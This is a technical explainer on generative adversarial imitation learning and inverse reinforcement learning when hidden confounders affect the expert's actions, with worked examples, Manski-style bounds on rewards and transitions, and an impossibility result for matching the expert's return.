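# Adversarial imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning with hidden confounders

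## Imitation by matching occupancy, and what a hidden confounder is

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert, without a score for its performance. The recordings, called demonstrations, list the situations the expert faced and what the expert did in each. These methods suit tasks that are easier to show than to score, such as driving in traffic, controlling a robot's limbs or managing a chronic disease.

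The simplest method, behavioural cloning, uses supervised learning to fit a function from situations to actions. Its weakness is that small errors lead the learner into situations the expert never met, where it makes larger errors. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains the learner on that reward. Adversarial imitation learning grew out of this approach. It trains the learner, here called the imitator, until a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's.

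The standard forms of these methods assume that the imitator can see everything the expert acted on, which is often false. For example, a doctor may notice how ill a patient looks, but the hospital database doesn't record it. If what the doctor noticed affects both the doctor's choice and the patient's recovery, it is a hidden confounder, and even a perfect copy of the recorded behaviour may then do worse than the doctor.

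### Occupancy

The usual model of a task that unfolds over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. It then receives a reward with mean R(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s,a,s′). Given s and a, neither the reward nor the next state depends on how the agent reached s. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. The reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

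The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and takes each action there:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

Suppose a cleaning robot has two states, docked and out on the floor, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The robot starts docked. At each step in the dock, it stays with probability 0.8 and leaves with probability 0.2. Once on the floor, it remains there. Its discounted count of steps in the dock is 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 5/3. The discount weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on add up to 2, so the discounted count for the floor is the remaining 1/3. Split by action, the occupancy is 4/3 for staying in the dock, 1/3 for leaving it and 1/3 for staying on the floor.

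The return under any reward function is the sum of the rewards weighted by these occupancies, Σ ρ_π(s,a) R(s,a), over all state-action pairs. If each step on the floor has reward 1 and all other steps have reward 0, the robot's return is 1/3. The policy can also be recovered from the occupancies. Dividing 4/3 by 5/3 gives 0.8, the probability of staying in the dock. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore have the same return under every reward function, which is why an imitator that does not know the reward might want to match occupancies.

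Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy. The count for each state has to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted inflow from everywhere else:

Σₐ ρ(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ T(s′,a′,s) ρ(s′,a′)

where p₀ is the distribution of the first state and the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s′,a′). These constraints are linear, so the possible occupancies form a convex set. They also contain T, a detail that becomes important once there are two versions of T to choose between.

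### From a game over rewards to a discriminator

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the expert's occupancy, ρ_E, and looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is best. This formulation has too many solutions. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) also points out that rewards on paths the expert never took can have almost any value, as long as those paths yield less reward than the expert's own.

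The usual remedy is to set the problem up as a game. One player chooses a reward function r that favours the expert as much as possible over the competition. The other chooses the policy that does best under r:

max over r of { Σ ρ_E(s,a) r(s,a) − ψ(r) − max over π of [ H(π) + Σ ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a) ] }

Here ψ is a regulariser, a convex penalty that rules out or discourages some reward functions. H(π) is the causal entropy of the policy, a discounted measure of how random its actions are, and it breaks ties between equally good policies in favour of the most random one. Solving the game as written takes a lot of computation, because each new candidate for r requires another round of reinforcement learning.

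Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that one can skip the search for r. Their argument has three steps:

1. The policy enters the game only through its occupancy. The entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy, the reward terms are linear, and the set of occupancies is convex. Under these conditions the two players can move in either order without changing the outcome.
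2. Let the policy player move first. The reward player then faces a fixed pair of occupancies and maximises Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − ψ(r). The value of that maximum is a standard object in convex analysis, the convex conjugate of ψ, written ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π).
3. The reward function has now dropped out. What is left is a problem about policies alone: minimise ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π).

So inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy is close to the expert's, where ψ determines how closeness is measured. (Ho and Ermon use costs instead of rewards, so their signs are flipped.) For example, a constant ψ places no restriction on r. Any mismatch between the occupancies then lets the reward player gain without limit, so the policy player has to match the expert's occupancy exactly. The rewards are then the Lagrange multipliers for the constraint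 ρ_π = ρ_E, and inverse reinforcement learning is the dual of occupancy matching.

Exact matching is not very useful in practice. A finite set of demonstrations leaves out most state-action pairs in a large environment, and an exact matcher would have to avoid all of them simply because they are missing from the data. Earlier methods, known as apprenticeship learning, restricted rewards to weighted sums of a few hand-chosen features. These methods scale well, but if none of the allowed rewards explains the expert's behavior, a policy can do as well as the expert on all of them and still behave quite differently.

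Ho and Ermon's own regulariser sits between the two. It allows any positive reward function and charges it according to the rewards it gives to the expert's pairs:

ψ(r) = Σ ρ_E(s,a) [ r(s,a) − log(1 − e^(−r(s,a))) ]

The penalty becomes very large when the expert's pairs earn close to nothing. Now write the reward as r = −log(1 − D), with D(s,a) between 0 and 1, and put this into step 2. The terms in ρ_E r cancel, and the whole problem becomes

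min over π, max over D of { Σ ρ_E(s,a) log D(s,a) + Σ ρ_π(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a)) − λH(π) }

where λ sets the weight of the entropy term. This is the objective of generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. The first two terms are the score of a classifier that tries to assign a high D to the expert's pairs and a low D to the imitator's. The classifier is called the discriminator, and the set-up is the one that generative adversarial networks use to produce realistic images. For fixed occupancies the best discriminator is D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), and its score is, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, a measure of distance that is zero only when they coincide.

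Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the imitator's policy. The imitator first runs its current policy to collect trajectories, and a gradient step improves the discriminator at separating these from the demonstrations. An ordinary reinforcement learning step then updates the policy, with −log(1 − D) as the reward. For this step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move at once so that noise in the gradient does not ruin the policy.

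Suppose the cleaning robot described above is the expert and the imitator starts by leaving the dock half the time. The imitator's occupancy is then 2/3 for each of the three pairs, while the expert's is 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The best discriminator outputs 2/3 for staying in the dock and 1/3 for each of the other two pairs, which gives rewards of about 1.10 and 0.41. The imitator therefore learns to stay in the dock more. Once its occupancy equals the expert's, D is 1/2 everywhere and every pair earns the same reward, so the imitator has nothing to gain by changing its behavior.

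Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a three-dimensional humanoid walk. On the harder physics tasks, it nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on one task, controlling a reaching arm, where it needed fewer demonstrations. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the environment as it took to train the expert from the true reward.

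These 2016 results matter here as the origin of the method, whose formal core is still in use. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation among several interacting agents, restates the same exchange of players and the same divergence as background. More important here, the 2016 experiments could not have exposed the problem that hidden variables cause. Ho and Ermon had trained the experts by reinforcement learning, as policies of the form π(a|s), and no hidden variable guided them.

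### Seeing an action and setting it

Every formula so far uses the same R and T for the expert and the imitator. Judging when this is valid requires a model that also describes how the expert's actions are generated. The standard choice is Judea Pearl's structural causal model. It consists of observed variables, unrecorded background variables, a probability distribution over the background variables, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from other variables. Running these functions unchanged produces the observational distribution, from which the demonstrations are drawn.

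An intervention replaces the function that normally sets the action with a chosen value a and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(a). The distribution that the altered model produces is called an interventional distribution. A policy can also replace the function, as happens when an imitator takes over from an expert.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a clinic. Patients' ages, rescaled to run evenly from 0 to 1, are the background variable u. The physician gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everybody else. Patients on treatment 0 recover if u is below 0.4. On treatment 1 they recover if u is below a somewhat lower threshold, say 0.3. Treatment 0 is therefore the better one for the clinic's patients as a whole. The records, which leave out age,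 point the other way:

| | Recovery rate among patients who received it | Recovery rate if every patient received it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.375 | 0.3 |

The first column holds P(y|a), the chance of outcome y given that we observe action a. The second holds P(y|do(a)), the chance of y when somebody sets the action without looking at age. Treatment 0 looks useless in the records because only patients too old to recover got it. If the records also include a state s, such as a patient's chart, the same distinction between P(y|s,a) and P(y|s,do(a)) applies within each state.

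A hidden confounder, then, is a variable u that is missing from the imitator's data and influences both the expert's action and what follows from it: the reward, the next state, or both. In the version of the Markov decision process that Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, study, each step has its own u, independent of the state and of everything earlier. The expert's action depends on s and u, the imitator's on s alone. This gives two reward functions. If R(s,a,u) is the average reward when all three are known, then

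observational: R̃(s,a) = Σᵤ P(u|s,a) R(s,a,u)

interventional: R(s,a) = Σᵤ P(u) R(s,a,u)

The two differ only in how they weight the values of u. The expert's choice of a carries information about u, so the demonstrations weight each value by how often it occurs when the expert chooses a. An imitator that picks a without knowing u encounters each value at its usual frequency. The same difference separates T̃, the transition frequencies in the demonstrations, from T, the transitions that the imitator's own actions produce.

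The difference between observing an action and imposing it can be large. In a second example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a shop manager decides each day whether to reorder stock, and unrecorded operating errors affect the decision, the next day's stock and the profit. When the shelf is empty and the manager chooses not to reorder, the shelf is full the next day 10% of the time. If a policy sets "do not reorder" on an empty shelf, the figure is 82%. The figures differ because the manager's choice not to reorder on an empty shelf implies that no error occurred that day, while imposing that decision does not change how often errors occur. Both sets of numbers describe a valid Markov decision process, so checking the demonstrations for the Markov property would not have revealed the problem.

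### What the data can fix, and what GAIL assumes

In general, R and T cannot be recovered from demonstrations, no matter how many are collected. A second clinic could be the same as the first except that treatment 0 cures nobody of any age. Its records would be identical to the first clinic's, since in both places only the oldest patients get treatment 0 and none of them recover. Yet giving treatment 0 to every patient would cure 40% in the first clinic and none in the second. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any environment that is a Markov decision process, there is another with the same R̃ and T̃ but different R and T.

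A quantity is point-identified when the data and assumptions together determine it uniquely. If the clinic had recorded age, and each treatment had been given to some patients of every age, the effect of each treatment would be point-identified, because one could compare patients of the same age. A quantity is partially identified when the data and assumptions only narrow it to a set of possible values. The clinic's records don't show how the 80% of patients on treatment 1 would have fared on treatment 0, so treatment 0's recovery rate for the whole population could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

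Standard GAIL needs none of this because it assumes the problem away. The assumption is what Ruan and colleagues call causal consistency:

R̃(s,a) = R(s,a) and T̃(s,a,s′) = T(s,a,s′), for all s, a and s′

(Their definition asks for the whole distribution of the reward to agree, not just its average. For returns the average is enough.) Under causal consistency the expert's return and the imitator's are weighted sums of the same R, and the imitator can look for a policy that solves

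ν* = min over π, max over R in the reward family, of Σ R(s,a) [ ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a) ]

The reward family is the set of reward functions the imitator considers possible in advance. The worst-case gap, ν*, is the largest shortfall from the expert's return that the best policy might still have. If ν* is 0 or less and the true reward is in the family, the imitator does at least as well as the expert. Matching the occupancies exactly guarantees this because it makes every bracket zero. With a restricted family, ν* can be negative, and the imitator is then certain to do better than the expert.

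Drop the assumption about rewards and the argument breaks at an identifiable place. The expert's return is Σ ρ_E R̃, because the expert's actions went along with favourable or unfavourable values of u. The imitator's is Σ ρ_π R. Even if the occupancies match perfectly, a difference remains:

expert's return − imitator's return = Σ ρ_E(s,a) [ R̃(s,a) − R(s,a) ]

The GAIL objective does not include this term, and the discriminator cannot detect it because it sees only states and actions. The term does not always hurt the imitator. The physician in the clinic uses age badly and cures 30% of patients, while an imitator that assigned the two treatments at random in the physician's one-to-four ratio would cure 32%. The imitator does worse when the expert uses the hidden variable well, which is presumably why one chose to imitate that expert.

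Transitions raise a separate difficulty. Ruan and colleagues stress that the imitator's occupancy is an interventional quantity, since it depends on T through the flow equation. An imitator that computes its occupancy from the demonstrations will use T̃ instead and may get it wrong. GAIL avoids this error if the imitator can practise in the real environment, because its trajectories then follow T. But the expert's occupancy satisfies the flow equation with T̃, and there may be no policy π(a|s) that reproduces it under T.

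## How matching the expert can still leave the imitator with a worse return

The smallest example of the failure, from Ruan and colleagues, has one step, two actions and no state. A fair coin sets the hidden variable u to 0 or 1. The reward is a XOR u, which is 1 if the action a differs from u and 0 otherwise. The expert sees u, always picks the opposite value and earns 1 every time. The recordings leave out u, so the expert seems to pick between the two actions at random with equal probability.

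An imitator that copies these frequencies perfectly chooses its action at random, independently of u. Its action differs from u only half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average. Yet its occupancy is the same as the expert's, 1/2 for each action, so the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for both. GAIL has reached its optimum, and more demonstrations or a bigger network would not help. Both actions have an average reward of R̃ = 1 in the demonstrations, but R = 0.5 for an agent that acts without knowing u.

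No other policy would have earned more here, but when the coin is biased, matching the expert can earn less than another policy that also doesn't see u. Suppose u is 1 with probability 0.8. The expert still earns 1, and now takes action 0 in 80% of the recordings. An imitator that matches those frequencies earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, whereas always taking action 0 would earn 0.8. GAIL's training moves the imitator away from this better policy. If the imitator never took action 1, the discriminator would give that action the highest possible score, since only the expert takes it, and training would then reward the imitator for trying it.

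### A horn that the camera does not record

Letting the imitator observe a state does not necessarily help. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from highway driving, where drones film the traffic. The state s summarises the speeds and positions of the surrounding cars, and the action a is whether to accelerate. Both are 0 or 1.

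In the version without hidden variables, the reward is 1 when a differs from s. A careless driver who accelerates at random earns 0.5 on average. The imitator knows only that the reward has the form αa + βs − γas, with α positive and smaller than γ. The best policy under every such reward is to choose a ≠ s, so inverse reinforcement learning finds that policy and earns 1.

The example now includes two variables the drones miss, a car horn u₁ and the wind u₂, each an independent fair coin flip. The traffic is s = u₁ XOR u₂, and the reward is 1 when the action a equals s XOR u₂ and 0 otherwise. Since s XOR u₂ always equals u₁, a driver who hears the horn and sets a = u₁ earns 1 every time. The imitator sees s, but s is independent of u₁, so the imitator earns 0.5 on average whatever it does.

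The calculation does not reveal this. In the demonstrations, the average reward is 1 for every s and a, which fits a reward family containing only positive constants. Under a constant reward, every policy has the same return as the expert. The worst-case gap is therefore 0, which would guarantee that the imitator matches the expert's return if R̃ and R were equal.

The horn affects the action and the wind affects the reward, but neither hidden variable directly affects both. The horn and the wind are independent overall, but conditioning on the recorded state s correlates the driver's action with the wind. For example, if s is 1 and the driver accelerates, the horn must have sounded, so u₂ must be 0.

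Behavioural cloning fails in the same way, so adversarial training is not the cause of the failure in these examples. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives an example in which the missing variable is the tail light of the car in front. A perfect copy of the driver's recorded behaviour earns 0.5, while the driver earns 1.

### Two parts of the gap

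When the occupancies do not match exactly, the gap between the expert's return, Σ ρ_E R̃, and the imitator's, Σ ρ_π R, has two parts. To separate them, add and subtract Σ ρ_π R̃, the return the imitator would have if the rewards in the demonstrations also applied to its own actions:

expert's return − imitator's return = Σ R̃(s,a) [ ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a) ] + Σ [ R̃(s,a) − R(s,a) ] ρ_π(s,a)

We call the two sums the mismatch term and the confounding term. Matching the two occupancies eliminates the mismatch term. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this term is at most half the total absolute difference between the occupancies, so it goes to zero as they converge.

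The discriminator cannot detect the confounding term because it does not receive rewards. If two environments have the same transitions and recorded behaviour, but u affects the reward in only one, GAIL trains on identically distributed data in both. It therefore learns the same policy, even though the confounding term is zero in one environment and possibly large in the other. In the coin example, a discriminator that also received rewards would detect the problem, since the expert's rewards are all 1 and half of the imitator's are 0. But imitation learning is meant for tasks without recorded rewards.

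With the biased coin, R̃ is 1 for both actions, so the mismatch term is zero for every policy and the confounding term is the whole gap. The confounding term is 0.32 for the policy that matches the expert and 0.2 for the policy that always takes action 0, so it depends on the imitator's policy, but GAIL's objective does not include it. The demonstrations bound R̃ − R, more tightly for actions the expert takes often.

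### When no policy can match the expert

Confounded transitions instead cause problems in the mismatch term. Suppose a driver is crossing a long bridge in gusty wind. At each step a gust comes from the left or the right with equal probability, and the car stays on the road only if the driver steers into the gust. Otherwise the car hits the barrier and stays there. The expert feels each gust and never crashes. The recordings contain the car's position and the steering, but not the wind.

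In the demonstrations, then, the car always stays on the road, whether the expert steers left or right. The imitator cannot observe the wind, so either choice keeps it on the road only half the time. With a discount factor of 0.5, the expert's discounted count of steps on the road is 2, while the imitator's is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, whatever its policy. If each step on the road earns 1 and each step at the barrier earns 0, the imitator's return is 2/3 lower than the expert's. Here R̃ and R agree, so the confounding term is zero and the shortfall comes entirely from mismatch.

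This time the discriminator detects a difference, since only the imitator's data contain crashes, but no policy available to the imitator would remove it. An occupancy determines its policy, so only P(a|s), the expert's action frequencies, could reproduce the expert's occupancy. If running P(a|s) under the true transitions T leads to different state visits, no imitator policy can match the expert's occupancy. GAIL then selects the closest achievable occupancy, which may not be the one with the highest return.

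### What kind of hidden variable it is

Most of the apparent contradictions between published results on hidden confounders come from different assumptions about what the hidden variable affects, how long it lasts, whether the imitator can practise, and whether conditions change after training. These differences can explain why one paper proves that imitation is impossible while another gives an algorithm for it.

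If u affects only the reward, the imitator can learn the true transitions from the demonstrations and calculate where its own policy would lead. If u affects only the transitions, the imitator has the right reward family but may mispredict where its actions lead. Ruan and colleagues have an algorithm for each of these cases, whose guarantee requires the worst-case gap to be 0 or less. When u affects both, they prove that no policy learned from the demonstrations alone is guaranteed to match the expert.

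Whether memory helps the imitator depends on how long u lasts. In the bridge example, each gust is independent of the last, so the imitator can't use earlier steps to infer the current gust. If u is instead a context, a hidden variable drawn once per episode and then held fixed, earlier steps contain information about its current value.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates this with an agent that starts in the middle of a line and has to find a goal at one of the two ends. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only the cells near it, and learns from the teacher to step left or right with equal probability until it sees an end. If each end is ten steps away and the student can see one cell ahead, it needs 81 steps on average just to see an end. A student with the same view and some memory could walk to one end, turn round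 if the goal wasn't there, and reach the goal within 28 steps.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) covers cases in between. It lets the hidden variable change during an episode and divides it into a part the expert knows and noise that nobody knows. In its airline pricing example, the experts who set profit margins know about seasonal demand, which the dataset omits. Fluctuating operating costs, which the experts don't know at the time, then shift the ticket prices. An imitator should try to infer the seasonal demand but not copy the effect of the costs, because the experts never intended it.

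An imitator that can practice in the real environment doesn't need to know T, because the environment supplies the transitions. On a simulated version of the bridge, it would soon find that it crashes half the time, which the demonstrations never show. An imitator with only recordings has to consider every T that could have produced them. This is why Ruan and colleagues' algorithm for confounded rewards collects trajectories by running the policy, while their algorithm for confounded transitions generates them from a worst-case model.

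However, practice doesn't help the imitator when the reward is confounded. In the coin example, the imitator never sees a reward, so no matter how often it acts, it learns only which actions it took. If it did see rewards, it could estimate R directly, but that would be ordinary reinforcement learning.

Finally, the distribution of u may change after training. R is an average over P(u), so a policy that worked well can start to do badly even if each action has the same effects as before for a given u. Suppose the biased coin now comes up 1 only 20% of the time. Always taking action 0, the better policy before, now earns 0.2 instead of 0.8, and the policy that matched the old demonstrations earns 0.32. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies such shifts for contexts that the imitator can see when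 it acts but that are missing from the recordings. Even then, an unknown shift can make the demonstrations useless if the context affects only the reward.

### Causal confusion is a different problem

Hidden confounding is easy to mix up with causal confusion, in which an imitator relies on something it can see that did not cause the expert's action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images showing the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded braking well but drives badly, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. A network trained with the dashboard covered learns to watch for pedestrians and drives well.

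More information can make an imitator worse. de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the imitator's input in several control tasks and Atari games. Behavioural cloning then needed many more demonstrations to reach the same performance, or failed completely. In Pong, the imitator with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better on held-out data but scored lower when it played. de Haan and colleagues also cite driving experiments in a realistic video game, where a network given the car's recent path averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for a network without it.

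The remedy is to find out which inputs to ignore. De Haan and colleagues do this by asking the expert what to do in selected states, or by running candidate policies and comparing their returns. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the state in which the system starts to identify misleading inputs, then masks them. It calls these inputs "observed confounders", which makes the terminology more confusing. Both papers deal with data that include the expert's real reasons, whereas the data in the coin example leave them out, so there is no input to mask.

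Practice should also help more with causal confusion than with a hidden confounder. An imitator that brakes only when the brake light is already on will drive towards pedestrians without braking. The expert's data contain no such state-action pairs, so a discriminator can pick them out. When the expert acted on u and the imitator chooses at random because it can't see u, the imitator's state-action pairs all appear in the expert's data too.

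The two problems can occur together. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, March 2026) describes a simulated ant robot that must find its way through a maze in the wind. The imitator sees a compass whose reading depends on the wind and the robot's orientation, both of which are hidden. During training, the reading is correlated with the expert's turns but doesn't cause them. When the wind changes after training, an imitator that relies on the compass steers into walls.

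Averaged over the tasks, plain GAIL reached 0% of the expert's success rate and plain behavioural cloning 5.6%. Versions that used a causal diagram to leave out the misleading inputs reached 40% and 74%, and two newer algorithms with the same adjustment reached about 90%. Because leaving out a few inputs improved the results so much, most of the shortfall in these tests probably came from the visible decoys and the change in the wind, and much less from the information that only the expert had.

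## Bounds on rewards and transitions, and why no guarantee survives full confounding

Demonstrations with a hidden confounder cannot determine R and T, but they do limit them. The recordings contain the outcome of each action the expert took, but not what that action would have led to on the occasions when the expert did something else. The economist Charles Manski used this fact to bound the effects of treatments that were not randomly assigned, and his bounds apply to imitation almost unchanged.

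### Bounding the reward

Take a state s and an action a, and suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1. R(s,a) is the average reward if somebody imposes a on every visit to s. On some of these visits the expert would have chosen a anyway, and on the rest the expert would have chosen something else. So

R(s,a) = P(a|s) · [average reward of a on visits where the expert chooses a] + (1 − P(a|s)) · [average reward of a on all other visits]

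Manski (1999), in *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems*, gets from this identity to the bounds as follows:

1. The first average is R̃(s,a). On visits where the expert chose a, imposing a would have changed nothing, so the rewards in the demonstrations are the right ones.
2. The second average never shows up in the demonstrations, however many there are.
3. It is still an average of numbers between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lowest possible R, and setting it to 1 gives the highest:

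R̃(s,a) P(a|s) ≤ R(s,a) ≤ R̃(s,a) P(a|s) + 1 − P(a|s)

Suppose the expert chooses between two actions in some state, takes the first 70% of the time with an average reward of 0.6, and takes the second 30% of the time with an average reward of 0.5. The bounds are then:

| | Share of the expert's choices | Average reward in the demonstrations | Lowest possible R | Highest possible R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
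| Common action | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Rare action | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Each interval has width 1 − P(a|s), so the intervals are widest for the actions the expert rarely takes. More demonstrations give better estimates of the endpoints but do not narrow the interval.

In this example the rare action could be better than the common one by as much as 0.43 or worse by as much as 0.57. Manski shows that, without further assumptions, the data never establish that one action is better than another. The upper limit for any action is at least 1 − P(a|s), which is at least the share of any other action, and that share is at least the other action's lower limit. The intervals therefore always overlap or touch.

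Bareinboim and colleagues apply the bounds to the clinic whose records leave out age. The bounds on the recovery rate are 0 to 80% for treatment 0, as found earlier, and 30% to 50% for treatment 1. The true rate for treatment 1 is 30%, the lower limit, because none of the oldest patients, who never got it, would have recovered on it. Tightening the bounds requires more data or assumptions, since the records are consistent with any values for the missing outcomes.

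The argument needs a known range for the rewards, because if they could be arbitrarily large, R would have no upper bound. An imitator doesn't see rewards, so it doesn't know R̃ either. But it does know P(a|s), so the bounds still limit how far R can fall below R̃, whatever R̃ is. The expert's return depends on R̃ and the imitator's on R, so this limit lets us compare the two returns.

### Bounding the transitions

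For transitions, replace the reward with a variable that is 1 if the next state is s′ and 0 otherwise. The same steps give

T̃(s,a,s′) P(a|s) ≤ T(s,a,s′) ≤ T̃(s,a,s′) P(a|s) + 1 − P(a|s)

The probabilities of all next states must also add up to 1. The demonstrations determine how a share P(a|s) of this total is distributed, and the remaining 1 − P(a|s) could go to any one next state or be split among several.

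On the windy bridge, the expert steers left half the time and always stays on the road. If the imitator steers left, its chance of staying on the road is therefore between 0.5 and 1, and the true figure is 0.5. In the shop example, when the shelf is empty and the manager decides not to reorder, the records show a full shelf next 10% of the time. When a policy imposes the same decision, the figure is 82%. This is possible only if 0.82 ≤ 0.1 × P(a|s) + 1 − P(a|s), so the manager must have made this decision on at most 20% of the days with an empty shelf.

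Bareinboim and colleagues also compute bounds for a simulated two-stage treatment. In one of the two possible starting states, the recorded policy chooses the same first treatment for about 98% of patients. Imposing that treatment moves a patient to a particular next state with a probability between 0.419 and 0.434. For the other treatment, the bounds are 0.007 and 0.992. The true probabilities are 0.426 and 0.450, so the two treatments have nearly the same effect, but this cannot be determined from the records.

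Their method allows the hidden variable to persist from one stage to the next, which widens the bounds on later outcomes. The only evidence in the records about the effect of imposing two treatments in a row comes from patients who happened to receive both. Of the sixteen intervals for the final reward, the narrowest is 0.24 wide and the widest is almost 1. In the Markov decision processes considered here, u is redrawn at each step, so the one-step bounds apply to each step separately and do not widen in this way.

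### How much plain GAIL can lose

Suppose that u affects only the action and the reward, and that GAIL has matched the expert's occupancy exactly. The remaining gap is the confounding term, Σ ρ_E(s,a) [R̃(s,a) − R(s,a)]. By Manski's lower bound, R̃ − R is at most (1 − P(a|s)) R̃. Write ρ(s) for the expert's discounted count of visits to s, so that ρ_E(s,a) = ρ(s) P(a|s). Then

expert's return − imitator's return ≤ Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ P(a|s) (1 − P(a|s)) R̃(s,a)

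This formula is derived here from the published bounds and is not a published theorem. The limit is exact because it is reached in an environment where an action earns its usual reward if it matches the expert's choice for the current u, and 0 otherwise.

The coin example with reward a XOR u is an environment of this kind. Each action has probability 1/2 and R̃ = 1, so the formula gives 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.5. For the biased coin it gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Both values are exactly what the imitator loses. In the clinic, which is less extreme, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.06. The physician cures 30% of patients, so an imitator that copied the physician's treatment ratio would cure at least 24%, and it actually cures 32%.

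The factor P(a|s)(1 − P(a|s)) is zero when the expert always or never takes an action in a given state. If the recorded state fully determines the expert's action, plain GAIL loses nothing, however strongly u affects the reward, because the expert's choice carries no information about u. The possible loss is largest when the expert's behaviour looks random. With ten equally common actions and R̃ = 1, it is 0.9 per step.

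An imitator can compute an upper bound on its loss without seeing any rewards, by setting R̃ to 1 throughout. A low bound means the loss is small, but a high bound is harder to interpret, because an expert who chooses at random produces the same action frequencies as one who responds to a hidden variable, and imitating the random expert causes no loss.

In the two-action example above, always taking the common action is also more cautious than matching the expert's action frequencies. The expert earns 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57. If both actions are as bad as the bounds allow, matching earns 0.7 × 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.339, while always taking the common action earns 0.42. The maximin rule chooses the action with the highest lower bound, and Ruan and colleagues' algorithms for confounded rewards and confounded transitions also plan for the worst case. But 0.42 is still well below the expert's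 0.57, and no other policy does better in this worst case.

### The impossibility theorem

Ruan and colleagues prove that this is not a peculiarity of the example. Let V_π(s) be the discounted return that an imitator with policy π can expect from state s onwards, and V_E(s) the expert's. Their theorem concerns demonstrations in which every combination of state, action and reward has positive probability, and it allows u to affect the action, the reward and the next state. It states that some environment produces exactly these demonstrations and yet has

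V_π(s) < V_E(s) for every policy π(a|s) and every state s

There is a single environment in which every policy available to the imitator earns less than the expert. The imitator cannot rule out this environment from the demonstrations, so no method of learning from them can guarantee the expert's return.

In one such environment, u includes the action the expert is about to take. If the imitator picks the same action, the reward and next state are generated as in the demonstrations. If it picks any other action, the reward is 0 and the next state is the one from which the expert's return would be lowest. The expert always takes the action included in u, so the demonstrations never contain these penalties.

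**One step.** When the task has a single step, only the reward matters. In this environment R(s,a) = P(a|s) R̃(s,a), the lower limit of Manski's bound. The two returns from s are

imitator: Σₐ π(a|s) P(a|s) R̃(s,a)

expert: Σₐ P(a|s) R̃(s,a)

The sums differ only in the factor π(a|s), which never exceeds 1 and can equal 1 for only one action. If at least two actions contribute to the expert's return, the imitator's sum is smaller.

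That last condition is why the theorem requires positive probabilities. Without them a guarantee can exist, as it does in the clinic. Nobody in the records recovered on treatment 0, so the physician's entire 30% recovery rate comes from patients on treatment 1. Giving treatment 1 to everybody therefore cures at least 30% in every environment that fits the records, so it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the physician.

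Over several steps, the worst case also requires the worst possible transitions. Every next state except the worst gets its lowest permitted probability, P(a|s) T̃(s,a,s′), and the worst state gets the rest.

Suppose there are two possible next states, and the expert's expected return is 0.8 from one and 0.2 from the other. In the demonstrations, both actions lead to each state half the time, so the expert's expected return from the next step on is 0.5. If the imitator takes the action that the expert takes 70% of the time, in the worst case it reaches the better state with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Even if it does as well as the expert from there on, its expected return is then only 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.41. For the action that the expert takes 30% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.29.

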